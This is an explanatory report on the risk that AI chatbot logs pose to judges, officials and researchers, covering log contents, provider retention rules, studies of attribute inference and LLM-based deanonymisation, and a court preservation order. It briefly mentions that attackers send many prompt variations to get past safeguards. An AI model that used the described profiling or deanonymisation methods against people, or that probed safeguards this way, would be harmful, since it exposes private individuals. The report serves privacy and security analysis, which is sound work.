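# AI chat logs as an intelligence target: the risk to judges, officials and researchers

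## What are AI conversation logs, and why would an official's be worth having?

An AI conversation log is the stored record of what a person typed to an AI service and what the service answered, together with any files the person uploaded. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini normally create a log whenever someone uses them. The provider, the company that offers the service (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for those three), keeps the log on computers it owns or rents.

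Judges, ministers, civil servants and academic advisers use the same AI chat services as everyone else. Some of what they type concerns undecided cases or unpublished policy, and some concerns their health, their marriages or their doubts about their own work. A foreign intelligence service, a litigant or a political opponent might want to read it. How much they would gain depends on what the logs contain, which companies handle them, and how often people in public office use chatbots for anything important.

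### What a log contains

Most of a log is content. According to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the company collects prompts, uploaded files, images, audio and video, and data from any outside service the user has connected, such as a mailbox or calendar. The log also contains the chatbot's answers, which often restate the user's situation more clearly than the user did.

Chat logs also come with metadata, which is data about a conversation rather than its content. OpenAI's metadata includes the account holder's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information, plus the date and time of each request, the device and its operating system, and the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. The company estimates the user's rough location from the IP address and can receive a precise one if the user allows it. A user who connects a phone's address book also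 gives OpenAI contact details for people who may never have used ChatGPT. An official's contacts could include colleagues, informants or family.

Many chatbots also have a "memory" feature. When it is on, ChatGPT carries details from one conversation into later ones, so a remark about a child's illness in March can shape an answer in October. Memory is useful to an adversary because a few saved lines may hold what would otherwise take hours to find in old chats. OpenAI lists deleting conversations and deleting saved memories as separate actions, so a user who clears one has not necessarily cleared the other.

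The type of account affects who else can see this material. A consumer account is a free or paid personal account under the provider's standard terms. A managed account is one that an employer or government supplies under a contract with its own data terms. Its administrators may be able to read what staff type, as they can with ChatGPT's business products. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company may receive information from advertisers about people on its Free and Go consumer plans, including what they bought, to measure how well its adverts work.

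### How a message travels

Someone typing into ChatGPT sees one company, but the text may pass through several. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026) names the outside firms that handle data for its business products and for its API, the connection through which other companies' software sends text to its models. A message goes roughly like this:

1. It leaves the user's browser and reaches a content delivery network, a relay that sits near the user. OpenAI uses Cloudflare, at whichever data centre is closest.
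2. It arrives at rented computers where the model runs and writes the answer. OpenAI lists six cloud suppliers, among them Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Amazon. Microsoft alone may process the data in 23 countries.
3. The answer travels back to the browser, and a copy of the exchange ordinarily stays behind. One supplier on the list, Snowflake, provides data warehousing in the United States.
4. If OpenAI's software flags a message as a breach of its rules, the company may send samples to contractors for review. TaskUs does this work from the Philippines.

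That level of detail applies to business customers. For ordinary chats on a consumer account, OpenAI's privacy policy lists vendors by kind (hosting, customer service, safety, web analytics) without naming them.

Apps that other companies build on these models add one more company that handles the conversation. A model host is a company that runs models on its own computers for other firms' apps, often unseen by the user. Rox's *Subprocessor List* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Groq and Baseten behind its product. Rox reports a zero data retention policy at OpenAI, Anthropic and Groq, which is a promise not to store prompts and answers routinely once a request is complete. Such a promise shortens the time a copy exists at the host, but it doesn't affect any copy the app itself may keep.

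### Why a log differs from an inbox or a search history

Governments already worry about officials' email, browsing and phone locations, so do chat logs add anything? Location data can show that a person visited a clinic, but the reason has to be guessed. Search history gives a better idea of the reason, but it consists mostly of fragments. Emails contain full sentences, but people write them for a particular reader and leave out whatever that reader should not know.

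Chatbot users have an incentive to disclose information, because more detail usually gets them a better answer. They explain the background, paste in the draft, say what worries them about it, and push back on the reply. The log therefore records the reasoning that led to a decision, including the options they rejected, in their own words and under a named account.

Chat logs mostly lack the record an inbox gives of who knows whom and what they agreed, so a thief who could choose only one might well choose the inbox. Chat logs are also unreliable as evidence, because people ask on behalf of friends, argue the other side to test a position, and invent details to make a question simpler. An analyst could misread a judge who asks for the best case against her own view. That ambiguity protects the judge less than it might seem, since a newspaper or a blackmailer can do damage with a passage that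 only looks bad.

People may also tell chatbots things they keep from everyone they know. *Chatbot Honeypot*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, argues that this applies to people with security clearances. They are not allowed to discuss their work, or the strain of it, with anyone at home, and a patient listener that is not a person can feel like an exception. The article cites research suggesting that patients may disclose sensitive health information more readily to a chatbot than to a physician, and a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that developers store "sensitive queries" that others could later hack or leak. Much of the article concerns companion apps such as Replika, whose users seek intimacy, and it offers no case of a spy service collecting such chats. It supports the claim that people confide in chatbots, but other evidence is needed to show that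 anyone hostile is reading the chats.

### Judges, officials and researchers

Judges' use of AI is the easiest to describe because some have told researchers and reporters about it. Federal judges in the United States have used AI to draft jury instructions, procedural histories and questions for hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026), and one magistrate judge in Florida used a tool during a hearing. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reported that early adopters in a National Center for State Courts study also used it to summarise long filings and draft speeches. A draft speech is of little use to anyone else, but a list of questions for next week's hearing shows a litigant which of its arguments the judge doubts, and a draft ruling in a large commercial case could move a share price.

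Officials include elected politicians, appointees and the staff who write for them. The European Commission's *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026), based on 31 interviews, found that civil servants in the European Union use generative AI for emails, summaries of reports and compliance checks. Logs of these tasks can contain information an adversary would want, such as a negotiating position, the name of a company under investigation, or a disagreement that two ministries deny in public.

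Researchers who advise or study government are less visible and may be easier targets, since many work outside government networks. They might give a chatbot unpublished findings, confidential reviews of other people's work, or notes from interviews with officials who spoke on condition of anonymity. If a ministry has asked a researcher about a subject, the researcher's questions to the chatbot can also reveal that interest before the ministry announces it.

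The logs of all three groups also contain personal material unrelated to their jobs, such as illness, debt, a failing marriage, a grievance against a colleague, or a political opinion that their office forbids them to voice. They state some of it outright, and software can infer some of it from the way they write. Personal material can stay valuable for longer than work secrets. A draft ruling loses most of its value on the day the court publishes the decision, but a diagnosis or an affair can keep its value for decades, including after the person moves to a higher post. Personal material is also harder for an institution to protect, because people type it at home, on accounts that the institution does not control.

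### How many of them use chatbots

The best evidence on judges' use of AI comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active US federal judges in four types of court and received 112 answers in December 2025. More than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly. The most common tool was the AI research feature in Westlaw, a legal database, which 38.4% had used. ChatGPT came next at 28.6%, or 32 judges, five of whom used it at least weekly. Of the 110 judges who answered a question about tasks, five used AI to inform decisions and two used it to make them.

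With 112 answers, sampling error alone can shift these percentages by up to about nine points either way, and judges with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply. The question listed tools by name, so the ChatGPT figure combines consumer and managed accounts.

In the survey, about 38% of the judges used AI daily or weekly outside work, well above the share who used it that often on the job, so for many of them the private log is probably the fuller one. Judges also do not always know about the AI use around them. Fifteen who said they did not use AI in their work had reported using one of the listed tools in an earlier answer, and several did not know whether their staff used it. One described a law clerk who finished a memo for the judge and then, out of curiosity, put the same legal question to an AI tool. The judge never learned which tool. Whoever runs it may hold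 a record of a question that was before the court.

More recent figures from Brazil's National Council of Justice, reported in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026), show that judges' use of AI is rising steeply but only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose it.

Surveys of civil servants are larger, but their questions are looser. The Gallup poll in Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* counts anyone who uses AI at work a few times a year as a user. A British survey, reported in Civil Service World's *Civil servants should be more involved in shaping AI adoption, report says*, groups people who have brought AI into their team's work with people who would like to. Google sponsored another of these surveys, Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026).

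| Survey | Who answered | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaitley and colleagues | US federal judges, December 2025 | 112 | 22.4% use AI in judicial work daily or weekly |
| Public First | Public servants in 10 countries, published February 2026 | 3,335 | 74% use AI |
| Makridis | US public-sector employees, late 2025 | Not given | 43% use AI at work; 21% daily or several times a week |
| Civil Service World | UK civil servants, 2026 | 2,067 | 72% have introduced AI in their team or would like to |

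The two surveys that cover American public employees give different figures for AI use at work. Gallup found that 43% use it, up from 17% in mid-2023. Public First found that 76% use AI in private life and that 72% of those also use it at work, which puts use at work at about 55% or higher. The lower figure is safer to plan around.

The safety of logs depends more on which accounts officials use than on how much they use AI. KPMG (2025) found that half of the Canadian public servants who use AI in their jobs rely on publicly available tools. Thomson Reuters found that about 27% of government professionals admit to using AI tools their organisation has not approved. Public First found that, among enthusiastic users in workplaces that provide few approved tools, 64% log in with personal accounts and 70% use AI for work without their manager's knowledge. So a good deal of government work probably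 ends up in consumer logs, next to the same person's private questions. None of these surveys covers elected politicians or outside researchers separately, so we can only guess at their habits.

### Deciding what counts as a threat

Heavy use does not by itself make a log dangerous. Military planners have a method for questions of this sort, called operations security or OPSEC: finding which harmless-looking details an adversary could piece together, and denying them those details. Flores-Wilkin (2026), in *Back to basics*, sets out the steps as the US Army teaches them at Fort Carson, Colorado. Applied to a chatbot, they run as follows:

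1. Identify the critical information. For a judge this might be a draft ruling, or a medical condition.
2. Analyse the threats, meaning who wants that information and how they could collect it.
3. Analyse the vulnerabilities, such as years of saved chats in a personal account with a weak password.
4. Assess the risk, and decide which protective measures it justifies.
5. Apply those measures.

Flores-Wilkin adds a sixth step, checking whether the measures work. The method suits chat logs because it concerns unclassified information. Officials know not to paste a secret cable into ChatGPT, but they are less likely to notice that forty ordinary questions, read together, reveal its subject.

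A chat log poses a risk only if an adversary wants it, can get access to it and would find something useful in it. A provider's engineer may be able to read a junior minister's logs but have no interest in them, while a foreign service may want them but have no access unless it can steal a password, breach a supplier, use a court order or buy the data from a broker. A draft of a speech that the minister gave last week would be of no use, however easy it was to get. Officials can do little about an adversary's intent, so they have to protect themselves by limiting access (through which account they use and how long the provider keeps the log) or by limiting the useful information they type.

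A threat that passes the test can do damage through profiling, coercion or a leak. Suppose a judge has spent some months asking a chatbot about sleeping pills, a custody dispute and the weak points of an expert witness in a current trial. Profiling means combining such data into a picture that can predict or influence what she does. A litigant's adviser might learn that she is exhausted, distrusts the expert and responds well to short arguments. Nobody threatens her, and she may never find out. Coercion means threatening to reveal the material, perhaps the pills or the custody dispute, to get a ruling or a favour. It works only if the log contains something she fears becoming public and the blackmailer can convince her that it is real. A leak means that the contents get out, and most of the harm may fall on other people. If her questions about the expert reach one side before the verdict,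 the other side has lost a fair trial, even if the judge's reputation survives.

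## What can a chat history reveal about the person who wrote it?

Anyone who obtained a judge's chats could use a language model to read through years of mostly dull messages quickly. The model can also infer things the judge never stated, such as her age, health or politics, from what she wrote. Researchers call this attribute inference, and most research on what chat logs reveal concerns it. But people also state a great deal about themselves outright, and when the account carries the writer's name, those statements are usually the bigger danger.

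### How a model builds a profile

Suppose the imaginary judge with the sleeping pills and the custody dispute has written 6,000 messages to ChatGPT in three years, or five to six a day. A program that profiled her would begin with what she said directly, which it could collect without guesswork.

Someone reading the judge's chats could also infer things from the topics she raises. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot to draft a short email requesting sick leave. The user has not mentioned her job, her relationship with her manager or her illness, but a model trained on a lot of text about workplaces can plausibly guess all three. Similarly, a run of questions about school terms and weekend handovers would point to the judge's custody dispute even if she never mentioned it.

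The wording of a chat also gives clues to how much the writer knows. *ProfiLLM* (David, Meidan and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that estimates a chatbot user's knowledge of computers. Someone who names a strain of ransomware and asks how to decrypt its files scores five out of five on that subject, while someone who writes that the PC wants money to free some locked files scores two. In tests on simulated users, a single message cut the error in the tool's starting estimate by more than half. A judge's questions would similarly show which areas of law she finds hard, which might be useful to a lawyer appearing before her.

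A chat history can also reveal patterns over time. Thirty questions about insomnia that start in the week of a separation and cluster before hearings reveal far more about a person than one such question, and an AI model can connect them across months.

In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated how personal information builds up in a chat history. They gave 300 simulated users 24 personal attributes each, taken from US census records, and had each user hold 80 conversations with an AI assistant. A model then tried to recover the attributes from the accumulated record. By the later conversations, it recovered more when the assistant could consult its memory of earlier ones, and that gap generally grew as the conversations accumulated. The assistant would mention an earlier detail, often as an assumption, and the user would confirm it or let it pass, so a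 hint became a recorded fact. Wrong guesses also persisted, since a user could correct one only by revealing the truth. Refusing to answer did not help much. Simulated users without health insurance declined to discuss the subject more often than insured ones, and a refusal pushed the model's next guess towards "not covered". Stronger models recovered more from the same records, so a log that reveals little today may reveal more to someone who reads it in five years.

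ChatGPT's memory feature brings together some details from separate chats, where anyone who opens the account can read them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 7,051 saved memories from 766 users and found that ChatGPT had saved more than 95% of them without being asked. It sometimes recorded a passing complaint, such as a cough, as a lasting fact about the person. OpenAI has since announced a version that builds its memory in the background from many conversations at once.

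### What people state outright

The best evidence from real histories comes from *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026). Zaman and Garimella recruited users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks. The users agreed to donate their complete ChatGPT histories up to February 2026 and to state their age, gender and country. The main analysis covers 1,057 people.

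A language model checked all 1.24 million donated messages for twenty kinds of personal information and found some in 34.5% of them. About a quarter of the flagged messages concerned the user's job or education, 19% habits and lifestyle, and 12% mood or state of mind. Family life and physical health each made up about 4%, and political views 1.5%. Hardly any users stated their age or gender. Users mostly revealed personal information while asking for help with something else. They did not become much more guarded over time. On average, the first half of a history contained 52% of its disclosures.

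The 34.5% figure is probably higher than it would be under most people's idea of personal information. The sorting model was told to assume that whatever a user asked about concerned that user, unless the message clearly indicated otherwise. One flagged message was about blocking adverts in a web browser. Under that rule, a judge who asked about a litigant's debts could be counted as disclosing her own debts.

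Zaman and Hoque looked for health information in the same donors' histories and found it in 21% of 179,057 conversations. Most of it was only mildly sensitive, such as an age attached to a question about exercise. But they rated 3.6% of all conversations as high or extreme risk, because these contained details such as a stigmatised condition, a patient number or the name of a particular clinic.

### What a model can guess from the rest

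Zaman and Garimella tested what a model could infer about users without their explicit self-descriptions. Software had already replaced names, places and phone numbers with generic labels. They used Llama 3.3, a model that Meta lets anyone download, to remove messages in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then asked the same model to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages, which it had judged to be free of such descriptions.

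They report the results as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine two kinds of accuracy. Take the label "woman". Recall is the share of actual women whom the model called women: 181 of 360, or 0.503. Precision is the share of the people it called women who really were women: 181 of 237, or 0.764, because it put 56 men in that group as well. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

2 × 0.764 × 0.503 ÷ (0.764 + 0.503) = 0.61

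The F1 score drops sharply if either precision (the share of people labelled as women who are women) or recall (the share of women the model finds) is low, so a model cannot do well by calling everybody a woman or by picking out only the few obvious cases. The F1 was 0.84 for men and 0.76 for gender overall, averaged across the groups according to their size.

| Attribute | Llama 3.3 | Conventional classifier | Always guessing the commonest answer | Median share of history needed |
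|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 5% |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 5% |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 70% |

The three middle columns are weighted F1 scores. The conventional classifier used word counts, style and topics. The last column covers only the cases where Llama settled on the right answer, and shows how much of the history it needed to do so. The smallest amount tested was 5%.

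Removing names and self-descriptions did little to hide where people lived, partly because the language of a message can suggest a country, as Portuguese suggests Brazil. Age was much harder to infer, and Llama barely beat the word-counting classifier at it.

The errors were lopsided. Llama read 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of 697 men as women. It got the country wrong for about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, often placing them in the United States or Britain. It correctly identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the explanations that the model gave for its answers. Again and again it treated technical subjects as a sign of a man or a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and up-to-date interests as a sign of youth. (A model's explanation does not always match how it reached the answer, but here the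 explanations fit the mistakes.)

That zero is little comfort to judges and senior officials, who are mostly over 45. It might protect them slightly if a stranger were searching thousands of unnamed logs for senior people and relied on a model's guess at their age, but a known official's date of birth is usually public. Only nine of the donors were 55 or over, according to Zaman and Hoque's breakdown, so the study includes almost nobody of the age at which people sit on a supreme court. The mistake also seems to come from a crude assumption about who uses modern software, so a better model may not repeat it.

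The failure also puts older officials at risk if someone believes a wrong profile. Llama would tend to classify a 60-year-old woman who asks a chatbot about spreadsheets and financial fraud as a younger man. An analyst who trusted that result might conclude that someone else had been using her account.

### Is a search history any different?

For 212 of the Indian donors, Zaman and Garimella also obtained Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing records, and asked the same model about more attributes. The figures are weighted F1 scores, with the best in each row in bold.

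| Attribute | ChatGPT | Google searches | YouTube searches | YouTube viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | **0.78** | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Age | **0.54** | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Voting | **0.52** | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | **0.83** | 0.72 |
| Income | 0.56 | **0.62** | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Gender | 0.88 | **0.90** | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Age, education and voting preference were inferred most accurately from chat logs, and gender, religion and income from searches. The gender scores make every source look more revealing than it was, because 174 of the 212 people were men and a model that always answered "male" would have been right 82% of the time. Voting preference, which a judge would probably most want to keep private, was hard to infer from any source.

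On this evidence, a chat log is about as useful as a search history for guessing standard facts about a person. But nobody tested the model on guessing what the person was worried about that month or which way they were leaning on a decision, where a chat log should have the advantage.

### One conversation about feeling low

In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested how much a single conversation can reveal about a person. They simulated patients to avoid collecting real patients' data, using 240 profiles from a US government health survey, a third each with low, moderate and serious distress. Anthropic's Claude played each person in a chat about not feeling like themselves lately, with instructions to treat personal information as private by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 played the chatbot. GPT-5.4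 then read each transcript without seeing the profile and tried to guess 21 attributes, from occupation to how often the person felt depressed, with up to three guesses for each.

In the worst case, the model recovered 15 of the 21 attributes. It correctly inferred that the user was a married 43-year-old woman with a master's degree who treated patients in a hospital, had an anxiety disorder and depression, and had received counselling in the past year. In a typical conversation, it recovered about 7 attributes if only its first guess counted, and about 8.5 if any of its three guesses did. The lower figure is fairer because some attributes have few possible values. Psychological distress, for example, has only three levels, so three guesses will almost always include the right one.

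Wang and colleagues also compared their simulated patients with transcripts of real counselling sessions. The real and simulated conversations each gave the model evidence on about nine attributes, but not the same nine. The severity of a person's depression was evident in 86% of the simulated conversations and 27% of the real ones, while age was evident in 47% of the simulated conversations and 88% of the real ones. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much a chat reveals about mental illness and understates how much it reveals about the rest of a person's life.

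Neither caveat reduces the risk to the judge by much. The simulated patients wrote about twelve messages each, so a judge could reveal as much in one bad evening. Longer conversations revealed only slightly more than short ones, and the most distressed patients revealed no more than the others.

### Can a model read someone's personality?

Someone hoping to influence the judge, not just embarrass her, would want to know her temperament, but the evidence that chat logs reveal it is weaker. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users and trained a small language model to place each person at one of three levels on each personality trait. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports a best accuracy of 61%, compared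 with 33% for random guessing among three equal groups. The model did well on agreeableness and emotional stability but poorly on conscientiousness. Longer histories improved accuracy, as did certain subjects. On chats about relationships and personal reflection, accuracy for extraversion was 44% better than the baseline.

In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) tested three larger models on 555 interviews in which people talked about recent emotional and social experiences, and concluded that the models' ability to infer personality from natural speech was still limited. The best current models are stronger than all of these and would probably score higher. Even so, a litigant who wants to know a judge's temperament may learn more from watching her in court for a morning than from a classifier that is wrong two times in five.

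### Putting a name to an unnamed log

Guessing that a writer is a woman in her forties does not identify her. The difference matters when logs circulate without names, as they do in research datasets and in any sale of "anonymised" prompts.

In December 2025 Anthropic published partly redacted interviews that its AI tool had conducted with 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, about their use of AI. The scientists' transcripts are probably the closest public equivalent to researchers' chat logs, since they show scientists explaining their own work to an AI. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) used widely available models with web search to link six of 24 interviews to specific scientific works, and in some cases to a single person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) ran their own system on 33 of the scientists and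 judged that it named nine correctly and two wrongly, though nobody can fully confirm those matches without asking the scientists.

Lermen and colleagues also ran a larger test on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities were known because they had linked their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed everything that directly identified the users and asked an AI agent to find out who they were. It identified 226 of them, or 67%, and was right in 90% of the cases where it gave a name. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. These users were not trying very hard to hide, so a cautious official would be harder to find. The low cost is more worrying than the success rate, because an investigator no longer has to decide who is worth the effort.

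Deleting names fails in these cases because the work itself identifies the person. When a scientist describes an experiment, somebody can look up the paper that reports it. Rulings could identify a judge in the same way, because a chat that sets out the facts of a dispute could match a published decision that carries her name. Neither Li nor Lermen and colleagues tried this with judges, but the approach ought to work on any log that discusses cases in detail. It would work less well on a log about recipes and holiday plans.

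### Reading a log that already has a name

Someone who gets into the judge's own account can skip all of this. Her name and email address are attached to the log, and her age and career are in her official biography, so the intruder only has to read the chats.

At the donors' rate of 34.5%, about 2,070 of her 6,000 messages would contain personal information. If the topics were distributed as in the donors' messages, about 520 of those would concern her job or education, 240 her state of mind, 80 her family, 80 her physical health and 30 her politics. At the donors' average conversation length, her messages would make up roughly 990 conversations. About 210 of these would contain health information and 36 would be high-risk.

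She would probably have first disclosed something about herself within the first few weeks. The median donor did so 14% of the way through their history, and Zaman and Hoque report that the median user in the main group wrote only 427 messages, 14% of which is about 60. People who write more do not obviously wait longer before mentioning themselves, so 14% of her own history, around message 840 and five months in, is almost certainly too late an estimate.

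The other numbers could be too high or too low. Most of the donors were under 35, and all of them were willing to sell a stranger their whole chat history, which people with something to hide may refuse to do. The judge has professional habits of discretion that a student lacks. She is also an unusually heavy user, since three quarters of the main group wrote fewer than about 1,200 messages, and few federal judges in the American survey used ChatGPT even weekly for work. At the same rate, a judge with 500 messages would have about 170 containing personal information. But judges may be less discreet at home, and people are not always alarmed by their own logs. When Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their histories, they were more often curious than distressed, although most found at least one inference uncomfortable.

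The total matters less than it seems, because a reader with bad intentions does not need 2,070 messages. Two might be enough, one about the pills and one about the custody dispute. The reader would not need a model to infer anything from them, though a model would save time by finding them among the 6,000.

The donors' disclosure rate is also a poor guide to the harm a log could do in court. Zaman and Garimella's twenty categories cover facts about the user, such as health, money and religion, but none is for confidential work. A judge's message asking whether an expert's figures add up might count as a disclosure about the judge's job, or might not count, yet a party to the trial would want to read it more than any other.

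## What do AI companies keep, for how long, and who in the company can read it?

The chatbot the judge used determines how many of her 6,000 messages still exist. ChatGPT keeps chats until the user deletes them, so all three years of messages would remain. Gemini and Copilot delete chats after 18 months by default, so about half would remain. Each provider sets its own retention period for logs and decides which of its staff may read them and whether to train new models on them.

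### Consumer accounts

The table compares the rules for consumer accounts at seven providers. It draws mainly on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and similar pages from Microsoft, Meta, xAI (2025), the maker of Grok, and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The companies revise these pages often, so the last column gives each page's date. A dash marks an unconfirmed point.

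| Chatbot | Kept by default | Erased after the user deletes it | Training, and how to refuse | Human review | Flagged or reviewed chats | Stored in | Date of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until deleted | Within 30 days | Yes; switch off in Data controls | Yes, for four listed reasons | Longer if security or law requires | US and worldwide | Oct–Nov 2026 |
| Claude | Until deleted | Within 30 days | If the user allows it; privacy settings | — | Text 2 years, safety scores 7 years | — | Jul 2026 |
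| Gemini | 18 months | — | Yes; switch off Keep Activity | Yes, a subset | Reviewed chats up to 3 years | — | Mar–May 2026 |
| Copilot | 18 months | — | Yes; opt out in settings | Yes, with no opt-out | — | — | Aug 2026 |
| Meta AI | — | — | Yes; submit an objection form | Yes | — | — | Sep 2023 (review), Mar 2026 (training) |
| Grok | Until deleted | Within 30 days | Yes; switch off "Improve the model" | Yes, limited staff | Longer for safety, security or law | — | May 2025 |
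| DeepSeek | As long as the account exists | — | Yes; opt out in settings | — | As long as the company needs to deal with the breach | China | Feb 2026; opt-out Aug 2026 |

When the judge deletes a chat, it disappears from her account at once, so someone who has stolen her password can no longer read it there. For the next 30 days, it can be read only by people who can reach the provider's own systems, such as its staff, a hacker or a court.

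*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compares the privacy policies of six AI developers. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The policies often left out essential information, and OpenAI had spread its rules over at least six documents.

Meta's rules are among the hardest to follow. According to Malwarebytes' *Your Meta AI chats might be public, and it's not a bug*, users who want to keep their chats out of training must submit an objection through a form in the privacy settings. Meta AI also appears inside WhatsApp, where end-to-end encryption hides ordinary messages from Meta but not conversations with the chatbot. An official who moved to WhatsApp for privacy could easily assume that those conversations are hidden too.

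DeepSeek is the only one of the seven that says it stores data in China. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that the data go there directly from the user, with no European company in between as a responsible party.

### Temporary chats, managed accounts and zero data retention

Temporary chats don't appear in the user's history and aren't used for training, but the provider still keeps a copy for a while. OpenAI may keep one for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Chats in Grok's version, Private Chat, also take up to 30 days to disappear. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours. It also keeps chats for 72 hours when users have switched off Keep Activity, the setting that saves their history, and its reviewers may still read those chats for safety reasons.

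Pressing a feedback button can remove much of this protection. If a Gemini user with Keep Activity off sends feedback on an answer, Google also collects the last 24 hours of chats and keeps the material for up to three years, separated from the account. Anthropic keeps feedback and the accompanying data for five years. xAI may train on feedback even from people who have refused training. A judge who marks an answer about an expert witness as unhelpful probably doesn't expect these consequences.

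With managed accounts, the employer makes most of these decisions instead of the user. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says that administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu choose how long chats are kept. The shortest period available is 90 days, according to OpenAI's entry in the app directory of Slack, an office messaging service. OpenAI does not train its models on data from business accounts by default. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says that Claude's business products keep saved chats until someone deletes them, and keep flagged chats for the same long periods as consumer products do.

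Microsoft uses the name Copilot for products with very different rules. It does not train on the chats of people who sign in with an employer's account. According to an older Microsoft page, the company has no standing access to the data in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office version, and has opted that product out of human abuse review. Users of the consumer version cannot opt out of human review. A court's security officer who knows only that a judge uses Copilot therefore can't tell which rules apply to the judge's chats.

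Zero data retention goes further. OpenAI never logs the prompts or answers of business customers who have it, so it has no stored copies to leak or hand over. But providers can withdraw the promise for particular models, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic began keeping for 30 days everything that business customers sent to its most capable models. Its reason was that some misuse shows up only across many requests, for example when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt to get one past the safeguards. The rule applied even to firms that already had zero-retention agreements, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026).

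Businesses objected, and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. In September, CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported a reversal, but its headline overstates the change. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still set a 30-day minimum for these models, including the newest, Claude Fable 5.2. Eligible customers could have zero retention until Anthropic finishes a system that lets them hold the monitoring data themselves. A ministry with a zero-retention contract therefore has to check which models it covers.

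### Why "deleted" may not mean gone

If the judge deletes a ChatGPT conversation about the custody dispute, it disappears from her screen and OpenAI schedules it for erasure within 30 days. If ChatGPT saved the court papers she uploaded to her Library, its file store, they stay there until she deletes them separately. For business workspaces, OpenAI may keep a deleted Library file in its backups for up to 30 more days.

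If she used Claude, an automated safety filter might have marked the chat as a breach of Anthropic's rules. Anthropic can then keep the text for up to two years and the filter's score for up to seven, even if she deletes the chat. Judges and researchers may have their chats flagged more often than most people, because a terrorism trial or a study of extremist groups leads to questions like those the filters look for. How often this happens is unknown.

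A reviewer may read a Gemini chat before the user deletes it. Google unlinks reviewed chats from the user's account before sending them to contractors. This protects the user, but it also means that deleting the chat history does not delete the reviewed copy, which Google keeps for up to three years. OpenAI's 30-day deletion rule has a similar exception for chats it has already separated from the account. The work described in such a chat may still identify its writer.

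Training creates further copies of chats. If a user has allowed training, Anthropic may keep their chats, without identifying details, in its training systems for up to five years. It leaves deleted chats out of future training, but cannot remove them from models already trained on them.

Users also have to trust that a company collects only what its rules describe. In July 2026 Axios reported on Grok Build, a coding tool from SpaceXAI, the company now behind Grok. In one test the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of data for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times the necessary amount. Elon Musk, who runs the company, promised to delete all the data users had uploaded up to then, but customers have no obvious way to check that he did.

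### The court order to keep deleted chats

A court can override any of these periods. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases. The newspapers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their work, but OpenAI was routinely deleting some of them. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI keep all its logs, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

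By May 2025 Judge Wang had received no commitment from OpenAI that it would preserve the chat logs. Her order of 13 May in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) directed the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, "until further order of the Court". The order applied even where the user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

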